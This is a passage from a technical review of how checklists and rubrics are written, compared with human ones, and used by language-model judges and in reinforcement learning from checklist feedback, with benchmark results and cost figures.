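Preference pairs are another source of criteria, because someone has already decided which response is better. *Rewarding Better Thinking for LLM Preference Alignment* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses them in its Thinking Checklist Reward method. Given a question, a better answer and a weaker one, GPT-4o infers what the better answer addresses and the weaker one omits, then turns this into two to seven checklist items that mention neither answer.

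Unlike the yes/no questions of an ordinary checklist, the items are noun phrases, such as "Historical context", with a short explanation. A judge uses them to grade the reasoning that a model writes before its final answer, and gives each item one of five scores from 2 to 10. The judge therefore has to make the kind of graded judgment that yes/no questions are meant to avoid.

GPT-4o wrote 70,482 items for 13,827 questions, an average of 5.1 per question. Liu and colleagues classified 5,000 of the items by the kind of thinking they require. About 19% concern the context of the question and 17% the needs of the user. Only 4% concern keeping track of explicit conditions, though such items make up most of a list like the one for Paris. Preference pairs can thus reveal considerations that users care about but don't state.

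Liu and colleagues also take the fact that almost no item occurs twice as a sign that the lists are highly specific to each question. But an item can have unique wording and still apply to almost any question, such as their example "Consideration of exceptions", which covers edge cases and deviations from the norm. They even prompt GPT-4o for items that generalize. Another weakness is that GPT-4o has to infer the reason for each preference. If an annotator chose an answer because it was longer, GPT-4o will probably still give a more acceptable reason.

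A checklist can be tested directly against a reference answer. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to answer questions about images, and many of the questions come with a trustworthy answer. The model that writes the checklist divides the items into essential and additional ones and gives each a weight from 1 to 3. Before it finishes, it has to confirm that the reference answer satisfies every essential item, because an item that the answer fails is wrong or unnecessary. For example, if the question is how many cars a photograph shows and the reference answer is "three", an essential item about the colour of the cars would fail this test.

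The test protects correct responses from spurious items, but it can't detect missing ones, so a list with a single easy item would pass. The same model writes the list and runs the test in one call, so the test may miss a misreading of the question. Many everyday requests have no reference answer, and for these Yu and colleagues skip the test.

A second safeguard works without a reference. Several models write lists independently, and another model call merges them, keeping the items that most of the models consider necessary and removing duplicates and irrelevant checks. This majority vote should remove one model's odd preferences, but it would also remove a subtle requirement that only one model listed. Both prompts include a warning against splitting the key points too finely.

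### How model-written lists compare with human ones

The most thorough comparison comes from *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026). The benchmark has 1,147 response pairs, each with a checklist that people wrote from the instruction alone. Two annotators worked independently, and a senior reviewer kept the items they agreed on. Most lists have four to six items. Some items cover needs that the instruction implies but doesn't state, such as rest breaks and accessible routes on a walking tour for elderly people.

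Zhang and colleagues then had models write checklists using five published methods: Cook and colleagues' direct prompt, CheckEval, RocketEval, OpenRubric and Auto-Rubric. They counted how many human items each method recovered and how many of its own items matched no human item.

| Method | Items per list | Human items recovered | Own items without a human match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cook and colleagues' prompt | 6.3 | 26.3% | 74.1% |
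| RocketEval | 4.4 | 35.4% | 54.1% |
| Auto-Rubric | 13.2 | 40.4% | 76.2% |
| OpenRubric | 15.4 | 47.5% | 72.6% |
| CheckEval | 14.6 | 53.8% | 68.7% |

CheckEval did best, probably because it starts from criteria that people have chosen. It still missed almost half of what the human writers considered essential.

Zhang and colleagues call the last column the hallucination rate, which is too harsh. The human lists contain only core requirements, so a list three times as long will have many unmatched items, some of which may be reasonable. Their ratings of how necessary each item is support this reading. Only 17.9% of model-written items received the lowest rating, compared with 10.1% of human ones. Missing items look like a larger problem than unnecessary ones.

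Gemini 3 Pro picked the better response in 57.3% of pairs without a checklist, 60.4% with a checklist it had written itself, and 82.5% with the human-written one. Across the seven models compared, accuracy was 22 to 28 percentage points higher with human checklists than with self-written ones. The gap is probably smaller on ordinary requests, because Zhang and colleagues chose difficult pairs, including many in which the worse response is longer or better formatted. All seven models are older than Gemini 4 and GPT-6.

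Sampling more checklists didn't help GPT-4o mini, which was right 48.0% of the time with four lists and 46.8% with 32. Rounds of revision made no clear difference either. Gemini 3 Flash reached 75.4% with only two randomly chosen items from each human list, compared with 58.0% with its own complete lists, so a few good questions were evidently more useful than a long list.

One of Zhang and colleagues' cases shows what model-written checklists tend to miss. A user wanted generic Java code to convert database queries from SQL to MongoDB in "all the cases", which is not realistic. The human-written checklist requires the response to admit this and to define which queries it supports. The model-written checklist has no such item, and instead requires the code to handle "all the cases" and to use particular software libraries that the user never mentioned. It therefore favors a response that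 falsely claims to be complete over one that admits its limits.

Another user asked what the savings would be on "120000 for 30 year", without giving an interest rate. The human-written list requires the response to notice that the rate is missing, avoid guessing it and ask for it. The model-written list checks the arithmetic, so an answer that assumes 3% passes and a request for the rate fails. This case is more debatable, because some users would prefer an estimate with a clearly stated assumption. The instruction alone doesn't determine which list is right, and the human-written list partly reflects a decision about how an assistant should behave.

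In specialist fields, the model writing the checklist may also lack the facts. *FinAutoRubric* (2026) compares generated lists with those of financial experts on three benchmarks. Direct generation matched between 32% and 46% of the experts' criteria when both the topic and the expected value, such as a particular figure, had to match. When only the topic had to match, every baseline method covered between 47% and 95%. Models can often identify that an answer should state a company's margin, for instance, but can't supply the correct figure. Topic coverage is also a poor guide to the quality of a list. The method Qworld covered more of the experts' topics than FinAutoRubric's own system, but its scores agreed least with the experts' scores on all three benchmarks.

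Human examples can help models write checklists that are closer to human ones. *RubricRAG* (2026) tests this on medical and research questions, where models captured the general intent of the human lists but not their finer clinical criteria. Including the same few examples in every prompt helped only modestly. Retrieving human lists for similar questions helped more, as did training the model on human lists. Part of the improvement may be stylistic, because some of the measures compare wording, and a model can learn to phrase items as clinicians do without learning which items matter.

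## Whether checklists bring automatic judges closer to human judgments

A model-written checklist can improve a judge's verdicts even if it misses half of what a person would have included, provided the judge would have overlooked even more without it. The test is whether the judge agrees with people more often when it has the list. In *TICKing All the Boxes* (2024), Cook and colleagues reported that exact agreement with human preferences rose from 46.4% to 52.2% when the judge used a generated checklist instead of scoring the response directly. Some later tests have found large gains, while others have found no gains or losses in agreement.

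### Six kinds of list and eight judges

Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues (2025), in *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?*, had GPT-4o write checklists from the instruction alone in six ways:

- Baseline lists have short, precise questions that reuse the instruction's wording.
- Specify lists also take likely answers into account, so an item may ask whether the response gives Mount Everest's height as 8,849 metres.
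- Shorter lists have half as many items as the Baseline list.
- Longer lists have one and a half times as many.
- Self-refine lists are Baseline lists that GPT-4o has rated, commented on and rewritten.
- Ticking lists come from Cook and colleagues' prompt, without its examples.

Eight judges, from 7-billion-parameter models up to GPT-4o, used these checklists for two tasks. On LLMBar, a collection of 885 response pairs, they chose the better response. Some of these pairs are designed to mislead judges, but human annotators agree on more than 90% of them. On InFoBench, the judges scored 250 responses from 1 to 5, and the target was the rounded average of three experts' scores.

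In both tasks, the judge answered the checklist items and then gave an overall verdict in the same output. The experiment therefore tests the checklist as a guide for the judge and provides little evidence about how well the pass rate works as a score. Furuhashi and colleagues repeated each judgment ten times and took the majority choice or the average score.

On LLMBar, six of the eight judges did worst without a checklist. On InFoBench, every judge did worse with at least one kind of checklist than with none, and four did worst with baseline checklists.

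| Judge | Best lists for choosing between responses | Best lists for scores from 1 to 5 | Kinds of list for which selective use made a significant difference on LLMBar |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Specify | Specify | 6 of 6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Shorter and longer | Longer | 3 of 6 |
| Gemma-2-27B | Specify | Longer | 0 of 6 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | Ticking | Self-refine | 0 of 6 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Self-refine | Shorter | 6 of 6 |
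| Ministral-8B | Ticking | Self-refine | 0 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Ticking | Specify | 0 of 6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Self-refine | Self-refine | 5 of 6 |

No method of writing checklists was best in every case. One reported result is also doubtful, because Furuhashi and colleagues list the longer checklists as both the best and the worst for Gemma-2-27B's scores.

### Using a checklist only where verdicts disagree

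The last column of the table concerns a selective rule. Furuhashi and colleagues reasoned that a judge needs a checklist only when its verdicts without one are unstable. They ran each judge ten times without a checklist and counted the votes for the less popular response, so a split of seven to three gives a count of 3. The judge uses the checklist if this count reaches a threshold $k$ and otherwise keeps its original verdict. With $k = 1$, a single dissenting vote is enough to trigger the checklist, while $k = 5$ requires an even split. When judges give scores from 1 to 5, the rule uses the standard deviation of the ten scores instead.

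Using checklists selectively made a statistically significant difference in 20 of the 48 combinations of judge and list type on LLMBar, and in none of the 48 on InFoBench. The 20 cases are not fully independent, since they all come from four judges, each tested on the same pairs with similar lists. Model size does not explain which judges benefited, since Gemma-2-9B benefited with every type of list and the larger Gemma-2-27B with none.

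Where the rule works, it is probably because a unanimous verdict is usually right, and a checklist can only make a right verdict wrong. But the rule takes a lot of compute, since the judge has to give ten verdicts before it is clear whether a checklist is needed. Choosing a good $k$ also requires some human labels.

### Why reasonable items can lower agreement

To find out which items help, Furuhashi and colleagues removed them one at a time. They did this with one judge, Qwen2.5-7B, on the lists that had clearly moved its scores towards or away from the human ones. The effect of removing an item is

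$$\Delta = |h - s_{\text{all}}| - |h - s_{\text{removed}}|$$

where $h$ is the average human score, $s_{\text{all}}$ is the judge's average score with the full list, and $s_{\text{removed}}$ is its average score without the item. If people give a response 4 and the judge gives it 3 with the full list and 3.5 without one item, $\Delta$ is 0.5. A positive value means that the item had been keeping the judge away from the human score.

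In the lists that had lowered agreement, about 42% of the items on LLMBar and 41% on InFoBench had a positive $\Delta$, though most of the effects were small. Furuhashi and colleagues read the 204 items with the largest positive values and considered more than 85% of them reasonable questions for their instructions. Of the 102 most harmful InFoBench items, 75 had a counterpart in the benchmark's human-written lists, compared with only 29 of the 56 helpful ones.

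Either the checklist items are worse than they look, or the human scores are inconsistent. Furuhashi and colleagues favour the second explanation. The InFoBench data partly support it, since the experts often gave the same response different overall marks, and no checklist can bring a judge close to all of them. Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026) analysed these marks in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*. They found that all three experts agreed on only 25.9% of the responses and gave three different marks on 20.9%. Without a checklist, GPT-4o's scores had a rank correlation with the human scores of 0.79 where all three experts agreed and 0.22 where all three differed.

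But inconsistent scores can't be the whole explanation, because LLMBar's annotators almost always agree and the share of harmful items there is just as high. The judge is a more likely cause. A 7-billion-parameter model may answer a reasonable question wrongly, or give too much weight to a single "no". Chance also plays a part. If removing an item changed the scores only at random, about half of the removals would seem to help, so finding that about 40% of items are harmful is weak evidence against the items.

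Overall marks and checklists also measure somewhat different things. In Huynh and colleagues' analysis, the experts' checklist scores correlated at most 0.55 with their own overall marks, so a judge that answered every item as the experts did would still often disagree with their overall marks. GPT-4o came closer to those marks with an overall score (0.54) than with the share of items satisfied (0.47), as did Llama-3.1-70B (0.47 and 0.42).

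### Small judges with a stronger model's checklist

The clearest gains come from giving a weak judge a checklist written by a stronger model. Wei, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *RocketEval*, first examined why small judges do badly. When Qwen2-1.5B scored responses from its own analysis, its verdicts matched those of Claude 3.5 Sonnet 36.4% of the time. When it worked from GPT-4o's analysis instead, they matched 58.2% of the time, close to GPT-4o's own 60.7%. The small model could evidently turn an analysis into a score but could not produce a good analysis itself.

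Qwen2-1.5B also gave inconsistent answers to more than half of the checklist items over three attempts. Its earlier answers affected its later ones. It often judged an item differently after a run of "yes" answers than after a run of "no" answers, and this effect was stronger for items further down the list.

RocketEval deals with each weakness separately. GPT-4o writes five to ten questions for each instruction, once, and these may contain the answer. For a question about the 15th day after Christmas 2024, one item asks whether the response includes "Jan 9 2025". The small judge then grades each item in a separate call, so that earlier answers cannot influence it. Finally, its confidence replaces the plain "yes" or "no":

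$$\hat{p} = \frac{P(\text{yes})}{P(\text{yes}) + P(\text{no})}$$

If the judge gives "yes" a probability of 0.45 and "no" a probability of 0.30, with the rest going to other words, the item scores 0.6 instead of 1. The response's score is the average over all items, so an uncertain answer affects it less than a confident one. If human scores are available, a second version of the method uses them to learn how much each item should count.

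Wei and colleagues compared this with ordinary scoring on MT-Bench, a set of 80 multi-turn conversations for which people compared the responses of six models. The table gives the share of human verdicts, including ties, that each judge matched. Random choice matches 33.3% of the verdicts and GPT-4o matches 66.6%. One person matches another 64.7% of the time.

| Judge | Own analysis, then a score | Six fixed questions | Instruction-specific checklist |
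|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Nemo (12B) | 57.8% | 53.1% | 63.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 55.6% | 46.9% | 63.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 37.9% | 43.9% | 57.9% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 31.1% | 46.5% | 60.7% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 32.6% | 36.5% | 33.6% |

The fixed questions, on qualities such as helpfulness and depth, made the two largest of these judges worse. The benefit must therefore come mainly from the content of the instruction-specific questions rather than the yes/no format. Llama-3.2-1B gained almost nothing, presumably because it can't answer even simple items reliably. Wei and colleagues didn't test the checklists with judges of about 70 billion parameters, which already matched 64% to 65% of human verdicts when scoring responses directly.

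Ranking whole models is easier than judging single responses. With checklists, Gemma-2-2B's ranking of 12 models had a correlation of 0.965 with the ranking from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote on responses. But Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B reached 0.951 by giving scores without checklists, slightly higher than with them. Either way, the savings are large. A thousand evaluations on WildBench cost about $71 with Llama-3-8B and a checklist, compared with $3,400 with GPT-4o.

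Larger judges also do better when each question gets a separate call. Huynh and colleagues found that GPT-4o's answers to InFoBench items correlated at 0.46 with the experts' answers when it received one question at a time, but at only 0.17 when it received the whole list, because it then leaned heavily towards "yes". Furuhashi and colleagues' judges answered the whole list in one output, so their results may well understate how much the same lists could help.

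### Strong judges and lists of their own

AutoChecklist's validation looks more favourable than Furuhashi and colleagues' results, since the preferred response scored higher in 70% to 75% of the RewardBench pairs. But Zhou and Tan didn't ask their judge, GPT-5, to choose without a checklist, and it might have done as well or better without one. The two responses tied in 15 pairs with direct lists and in 14 with candidate-based ones, but a holistic judge could still have chosen between them.

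*Support Vector Rubrics* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides the missing comparison for RubricBench, Zhang and colleagues' collection of difficult pairs, by testing three judges with and without checklists. GPT-5.4 chose the better response in 61.1% of pairs without a checklist and 60.3% with one it had written itself. Gemini 3 Flash improved from 57.9% to 60.1%, and the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B from 55.2% to 59.0%. With the human-written checklists, GPT-OSS-120B reached 83.1%.

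A strong judge's own checklist changes little, which is unsurprising because it contains only what the judge would already check. GPT-5.4 did gain five points from its own checklists on the benchmark's instruction-following pairs, but there are only about a hundred such pairs.

Models can produce useful criteria without people writing a list for each instruction. Sun and colleagues had a model extract criteria from 36,591 preference pairs, then trained a small network to select six for each new instruction. Using the selected criteria, GPT-OSS-120B reached 82.8% on RubricBench. The pairs come from HelpSteer3, which is also one of RubricBench's sources. Sun and colleagues removed overlapping texts, but the method may still have learned preferences specific to HelpSteer3.

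Even expert-written criteria can fail to separate good responses from slightly better ones. For *JudgmentBench* (2026), Yang, Chen and colleagues generated legal work at three levels of quality and had 51 lawyers evaluate it. The lawyers identified the better version in 66.9% of direct comparisons, but scores from expert-written criteria did so in only 54.2%. All eight automatic judges also did better with direct comparisons. About three-quarters of the comparisons on a single criterion were ties, so a single criterion usually did not distinguish the two versions. The better versions also tended to be longer, and Yang and colleagues estimate that about two-thirds of the lawyers' advantage over chance in direct comparisons is associated with length.

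### When a list helps and when it adds nothing

Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, show that a checklist can either help a strong judge or ruin its verdicts. They had Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 grade security reports with planted flaws. Without a checklist, Sonnet passed every report that left out an important finding, and Opus passed 75% of them. With six hand-written items for each case, Sonnet caught every flaw and passed 95.8% of the correct reports. With twelve items written by Opus, Sonnet still caught every flaw but passed only 4.2% of the correct reports. Most of the unjustified failures came from items that demanded things the task didn't require, such as advice on how to fix the problem. Changing the judge made a difference of only a few points.

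The same danger appears on RAGTruth, where human annotators marked whether responses were faithful to their sources. Asgari and colleagues gave Sonnet lists of general questions about faithfulness and required a "yes" to every question.

| List | Faithful responses passed | Unfaithful responses caught | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.6% | 88.1% | 84.4% |
| 3 items | 77.5% | 92.5% | 85.0% |
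| 6 items | 55.6% | 96.2% | 75.9% |
| 10 items | 41.2% | 95.0% | 68.1% |

A three-item checklist made almost no difference overall, and a ten-item checklist made the judge much worse. Several of the added items forbid any conclusion that goes beyond the source, but the annotators had accepted modest inferences. Strict success magnifies such mismatches. When Sonnet instead read the same ten requirements as a paragraph and gave a single verdict, it passed 75.0% of the faithful responses.

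A checklist helps when it names something that matters to the human raters and that the judge would otherwise miss. It may give a small judge the correct answer, or point a strong one to an omission. It adds nothing if the judge already checks every item, and items the raters don't care about move the judge's decisions further from theirs.

Agreement between automatic judges is a poor indicator of whether they agree with humans. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, had Claude Opus 5.5 clarify the criteria on which five judges disagreed most. On news summaries, the judges' agreement with each other rose by 0.069 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but their agreement with human experts did not detectably change. On medical conversations and open-ended dialogue, neither kind of agreement clearly improved.

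A few human labels can improve checklists further. In Asgari and colleagues' security task, Opus revised its own lists after seeing 36 reports labelled "pass" or "fail". It made advice on fixes optional and added a question about whether the report mentioned every other real weakness. When Opus later reviewed the lists without labels, it deleted that question as too vague. The judge then caught between 8% and 25% of unanticipated omissions, down from 100%.

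## How checklist scores become training data

A checklist score can be some way off human marks and still be useful for training. Direct preference optimization (DPO) only needs to know which of two responses is better, so a scoring error does harm only when it puts the worse response first. Viswanathan and colleagues rely on this in reinforcement learning from checklist feedback (RLCF), which turns 130,000 instructions and their checklists into preference pairs without any human labels:

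1. The policy writes two responses to each instruction.
2. A much larger model scores both responses on every checklist item, and a verifier program also scores the items that code can check exactly.
3. A weighted mean combines the item scores into one score per response.
4. The 40% of pairs that differ most on some item become training data for DPO.

### Instructions and responses

The instructions come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people around the world and AI models. Viswanathan and colleagues leave out conversations that are toxic, not in English or longer than two turns. The remaining instructions and their candidate-based checklists make up the WildChecklists dataset. The instructions are kept as users typed them, such as a request to translate "Hello how are you doing?" into Spanish, whereas some earlier methods rewrote instructions to make them more complex.

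In the main experiments, the policy is Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model already trained with instruction tuning and reinforcement learning. It writes both responses at a temperature of 1.3. A temperature above 1 raises the chance of picking unlikely words, so the two responses differ more. To exclude very unlikely words, the model picks each word only from the most probable candidates, which together hold 90% of the probability.

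Even so, some responses are incoherent. In two of the three example pairs that Viswanathan and colleagues print, one response is a jumble of languages. One attempt at the Spanish translation starts with "¿CÓMO TE ESTÁS" and continues in fragments of English and Chinese. Without a checklist, the larger model that serves as the judge gave both translations 100 points. Even a correct ranking of such a pair teaches the policy little, because the policy would rarely write the incoherent response at an ordinary temperature. Three examples are too few to show how common these pairs are in the training data.

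### Scoring one checklist item

The judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, answers each checklist item with a number from 0 to 100, even though the items are yes/no questions. A translation that omits one word can therefore score higher than one that omits half the sentence.

The scoring prompt explains five points on the scale with sample responses to a request for a vegan meat substitute. The responses must be factually detailed and humorous. One sample scores 100 for factual detail although it isn't funny, because humour is a separate requirement. The prompt is less consistent elsewhere. It opens with general questions about relevance and tone, but ends by telling the judge to ignore anything the checklist question doesn't imply. One explanation also criticises a claim about children liking mushrooms that isn't in the sample response.

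A single score from 0 to 100 is noisy, so Viswanathan and colleagues sample 25 scores for each item and take the average. If single scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, the average of 25 has a standard deviation of only 4. Averaging doesn't correct mistakes that the judge makes every time, and language models often make such mistakes about exact properties of a text, such as how many times a letter occurs.

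Verifier programs are meant to catch these mistakes. A language model writes a short Python function for a checklist item only if it is certain that the function will check the requirement exactly. To discourage guessing, the prompt describes a "reliable and cheap" human expert who will handle everything else, and recommends deferring to this expert 95% of the time. The expert is fictional, and only the 72B judge grades the deferred items.

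The prompt includes an example of each decision. A function can check whether a text contains any Arabic by looking for characters in the Arabic ranges of Unicode, the standard numbering of written characters. The model should defer on whether a course plan includes two mid-term exams and a final, because a plan can describe exams in many ways.

An item's score is the average of the judge's score and the program's result, which counts as 100 for "yes" and 0 for "no". An earlier method, AutoIF, runs programs on test cases and discards the bad ones. RLCF skips this step, which makes it simpler but lets faulty programs through. Averaging limits a faulty program's effect on an item's score to 50 points, but it also halves the influence of a correct program.

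The Spanish translations show the effect of a faulty program. Their checklist asks whether the text is in Spanish and whether the translation is accurate and complete, with equal weights. The program gave 100 to both the correct translation and the jumble, while the judge gave them 95.2 and 0. Assuming that the program applied only to the question about Spanish, the correct translation still scores higher overall, at about 96 against 25. But under the prompt's rule, this program should not have been written, because a short function can't determine exactly whether a text is in Spanish.

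### From item scores to a preference

Take the checklist for "make a sentence with 'dense'", which requires the word itself (weight 100) and a coherent, grammatical sentence (weight 75). Suppose the policy writes these two responses:

- Response A: "The dense fog it covered the whole valley."
- Response B: "London is a densely populated city."

The scores below are invented, and they leave out the universal item that RLCF adds to every list.

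| Response | Item | Weight | Judge | Program | Item score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Contains "dense" | 100 | 90 | 100 | 95 |
| A | Coherent and grammatical | 75 | 60 | none | 60 |
| B | Contains "dense" | 100 | 85 | 0 | 42.5 |
| B | Coherent and grammatical | 75 | 95 | none | 95 |

The weighted means are

$$\text{A} = \frac{100 \cdot 95 + 75 \cdot 60}{175} = 80, \qquad \text{B} = \frac{100 \cdot 42.5 + 75 \cdot 95}{175} = 65$$

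so A becomes the preferred response and B the rejected one. The judge alone would have chosen B, by 89 to 77, because it treats "densely" as close enough. The result also depends on how the program searches. If it looks for the letters "dense" instead of the whole word, it finds them in "densely", and B wins by 94 to 80. Both versions of the program are reasonable readings of the checklist item, and they train the policy in opposite directions.

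A weighted mean also lets a good score on one item make up for a failure on another. If A's grammar scored 0 and B's 100, B would win by 67 to 54 without containing the word. Liu and Wang (2026), in *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, rule this out. Their lists separate hard rules, which a response either meets or breaks, from principles, which the judge scores from 0 to 100. The total is

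$$\text{total} = h + \frac{\bar{p}}{101}$$

where $h$ is the number of hard rules that the response meets and $\bar{p}$ is its average score on the principles. The principles together always add less than 1, so they only decide between responses that meet equally many hard rules. If the word "dense" is a hard rule and grammar a principle, A scores 1 + 60/101, or 1.59, and B scores 0.94. A would win even with a grammar score of 0, though a garbled sentence containing "dense" may be no more use to the user than a fluent one without it.

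Liu and Wang's judge can write a program while it grades a response, read the output and base its verdict on that, so a correct program's result isn't averaged with a mistaken reading of the response. Programs ran in 58.9% of the gradings in their training data.

Another option is to change the weights. RLCF takes them from the checklist, so they are the same for all responses. In *Check Your Work*, Cook, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026) give more weight to items that separate the responses being compared, so that trivial or redundant items don't dilute the score. With this weighting, they improved Qwen3-8B's win rate by 11.8% on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a judge compares a model's responses with those of a reference model. The weighting should matter less in RLCF, where an item on which both responses score the same can't change their order anyway, than in methods such as group relative policy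 optimization (GRPO), which use the sizes of the scores. One risk is that an item can separate responses without being important. If several accounts of dyspraxia in the fire service differ mainly in length, an item on concision will gain weight whether or not the user cares about it.

### Which pairs the policy learns from

RLCF keeps the 40% of pairs with the largest difference on any single item. The invented pair has a good chance of being kept, because the two responses differ by 52.5 points on the first item, although their overall scores are only 15 points apart. The items favour different responses, so the preference depends on the weights. B would have won if the grammar item had weighed more than one and a half times as much as the word item.

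Two real pairs have score gaps near the extremes. The policy answered one request twice, each time with a good sentence about forests. Both responses passed the program, and the judge gave them 97.3 and 96.6, so the policy can learn almost nothing from this pair. The two responses about dyspraxia scored 83.6 and 13.6, because the second soon switches from English to Chinese and goes off topic.

About 52,000 of the 130,000 pairs remain. Training makes two passes over them in batches of 1,024, for a total of only about a hundred updates. In DPO, a pair with scores of 80 and 65 counts as much as one with scores of 83.6 and 13.6.

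To see whether the filter explained RLCF's gains, Viswanathan and colleagues tried selecting pairs by the difference in overall score instead. When they discarded 20% or 40% of the pairs, the two filters gave nearly the same results on InFoBench and on FollowBench, a benchmark that adds conditions to an instruction level by level. When they discarded 90%, the results fell sharply with either filter. They conclude that the policy also benefits from harder pairs, in which the two responses are more alike. But discarding 90% leaves only about 13,000 pairs, so the drop may come from having less data. Training on a random selection of the same size would have separated the two explanations.

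### Whether the programs help

Viswanathan and colleagues also trained some policies using only the judge's scores, and one using only the programs' results. They used both Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and the base model Qwen2.5-7B, which has had no instruction tuning. The table shows strict success rates for FollowBench, and win rates against a GPT-4 model for Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval.

| Starting model and benchmark | Before training | Judge and programs | Judge only | Programs only |
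|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, FollowBench | 71.4% | 75.3% | 73.8% | 73.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, FollowBench | 38.8% | 51.7% | 55.3% | – |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Arena-Hard | 19.6% | 19.4% | 23.1% | – |
| Qwen2.5-7B, AlpacaEval | 8.9% | 11.2% | 11.0% | – |

For the instruction-tuned model, combining the judge with programs did best, with an overall lead of 1.5 points. The policy trained with the combination followed more of the content conditions than the policy trained with the judge alone (66.4% against 55.2%), although code can hardly check content. It followed fewer of the format conditions (64.0% against 68.7%), which code is good at checking. If the programs had helped by catching errors that the judge misses, this pattern should have been reversed, so the overall lead may be partly chance.

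The base model did better overall without the programs. Its strict success on FollowBench was 3.6 points higher, and its win rate on Arena-Hard was 3.7 points higher. On AlpacaEval the two versions were about equal, but after a correction for response length, the version without programs led by 13.9% to 10.5%. This may be because a base model writes more broken text, and programs that check only the surface give such text credit, as with the Spanish jumble. Testing the programs first, as AutoIF does, might well make them more useful, but this experiment can't show that.

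### Candidate-based and direct lists in training

Candidate-based lists take more work to write than direct ones because four small models must first produce responses that may contain failures. Viswanathan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with each kind of list to test whether the extra work is worthwhile. IFEval, which uses conditions that code can check, has four results. It counts the prompts on which the model met every condition and the individual conditions it met, each with exact grading and with lenient grading, which tidies up the response first.

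| Measure | Before training | Direct lists | Candidate-based lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval, whole prompts, lenient | 75.0 | 74.3 | 77.3 |
| IFEval, whole prompts, exact | 72.5 | 69.5 | 72.6 |
| IFEval, single conditions, lenient | 81.8 | 81.5 | 84.1 |
| IFEval, single conditions, exact | 79.9 | 77.9 | 80.3 |
| IFEval, average of the four | 77.3 | 75.8 | 78.6 |
| InFoBench, all requirements pooled | 78.1 | 84.3 | 84.1 |
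| FollowBench, share of conditions met | 82.6 | 82.5 | 84.4 |
| FollowBench, strict success | 71.4 | 72.8 | 75.3 |

The paper reports an IFEval average of 76.9 for direct lists, but the four results average 75.8. The correction strengthens the case for candidate-based lists, which lead by 2.8 points rather than 1.7. Training with direct lists lowered the average by 1.5 points rather than 0.4.

Candidate-based lists also did better on FollowBench, by about two to three points, but on InFoBench both kinds raised the score by six points. InFoBench's own questions mostly restate the conditions in the instruction, as direct lists do, which may be why direct lists did as well there. The four IFEval results are less reliable than four independent results would be, because they all come from the same responses. Viswanathan and colleagues also say that their models' results on this benchmark varied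 moderately.

They offer two explanations for the difference. RLCF may need detailed and objective items, which candidate-based lists provide more often. Alternatively, direct lists may contain little that is new to a model already trained to follow instructions, whereas lists of likely failures add new information. These explanations lead to different predictions for the base model, which has more to learn from the plain requirements of a request, but the comparison covers only the instruction-tuned model.

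Liu and Wang argue that candidate-based lists may omit requirements that every sampled response meets or that every one breaks. Within RLCF, the first kind of omission is fairly harmless as long as the policy's two responses also meet the requirement, since the item would have raised both scores. It matters more if someone uses the same lists for another model with different weaknesses. Liu and Wang therefore have their model write lists from the instruction alone, after reasoning about what the user wants and how a response could fail while still looking relevant. This provides some of the benefit of seeing sample failures without tying the list to particular responses.

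In Zhou and Tan's test, direct lists were slightly more accurate than candidate-based ones at identifying the better of two responses. This also seems to conflict with these training results, but the test involved no training, and Liu and Wang found that a grader with higher accuracy on such pairs doesn't necessarily produce a better policy.

### What the grading costs

The judge uses nearly all of RLCF's computing time. With five items per checklist and 25 samples per item, grading two responses to each of 130,000 instructions requires 32.5 million scores. Viswanathan and colleagues measured how long the grading took with fewer samples on one machine with eight H100 processors.

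| Scores sampled per item | Hours on eight H100s | Processor hours |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 32 | 256 |
| 5 | 40 | 320 |
| 10 | 72 | 576 |
| 25 | 92 | 736 |

DPO training took about three hours on the same hardware. Increasing the samples per item from 3 to 25 produced more than eight times as many scores, but scoring took less than three times as long, presumably because the judge processes the instruction and response only once for all samples of an item.

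On IFEval and InFoBench, the policies did about equally well with any of these sample counts. On FollowBench, the gains were less consistent with fewer than 25 samples, and results dropped markedly for conditions on content and on the situation described in the request. This is roughly what one would expect from averaging, since a few samples are enough to detect clear failures, but detecting small differences on ambiguous conditions takes many. Suppose again that single scores have a standard deviation of 20 points. If the true scores of two responses differ by 50 points on an item, three samples each will almost always put them in the right order. If they differ by 10, three samples get the order wrong about 27% of the time, and 25 samples about 4%. Five samples are a sensible choice for a developer with a limited budget, since they cut the time required by more than half.

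Reusing the graded pairs to train several models can save further grading. Viswanathan and colleagues released their data, models and code. The NeurIPS version of *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* reports that RLCF also improved Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and OLMo 2 7B Instruct off-policy, meaning the models learned from responses they had not written. However, reused pairs no longer reflect each model's own typical mistakes.

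A much smaller judge may also be good enough. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses Qwen3-1.7B as a judge without having it write a verdict. The model reads the question, the response and one checklist item, and a linear classifier uses the model's internal state to predict whether GPT-4o would mark the item as satisfied. On science questions, the classifier's agreement with GPT-4o was 0.835, where 1 is perfect. When the models wrote verdicts instead, Qwen3-1.7B scored 0.443 and an 8-billion-parameter model scored 0.609. The small model's internal state evidently contains much more information about the response than its written verdicts reflect.

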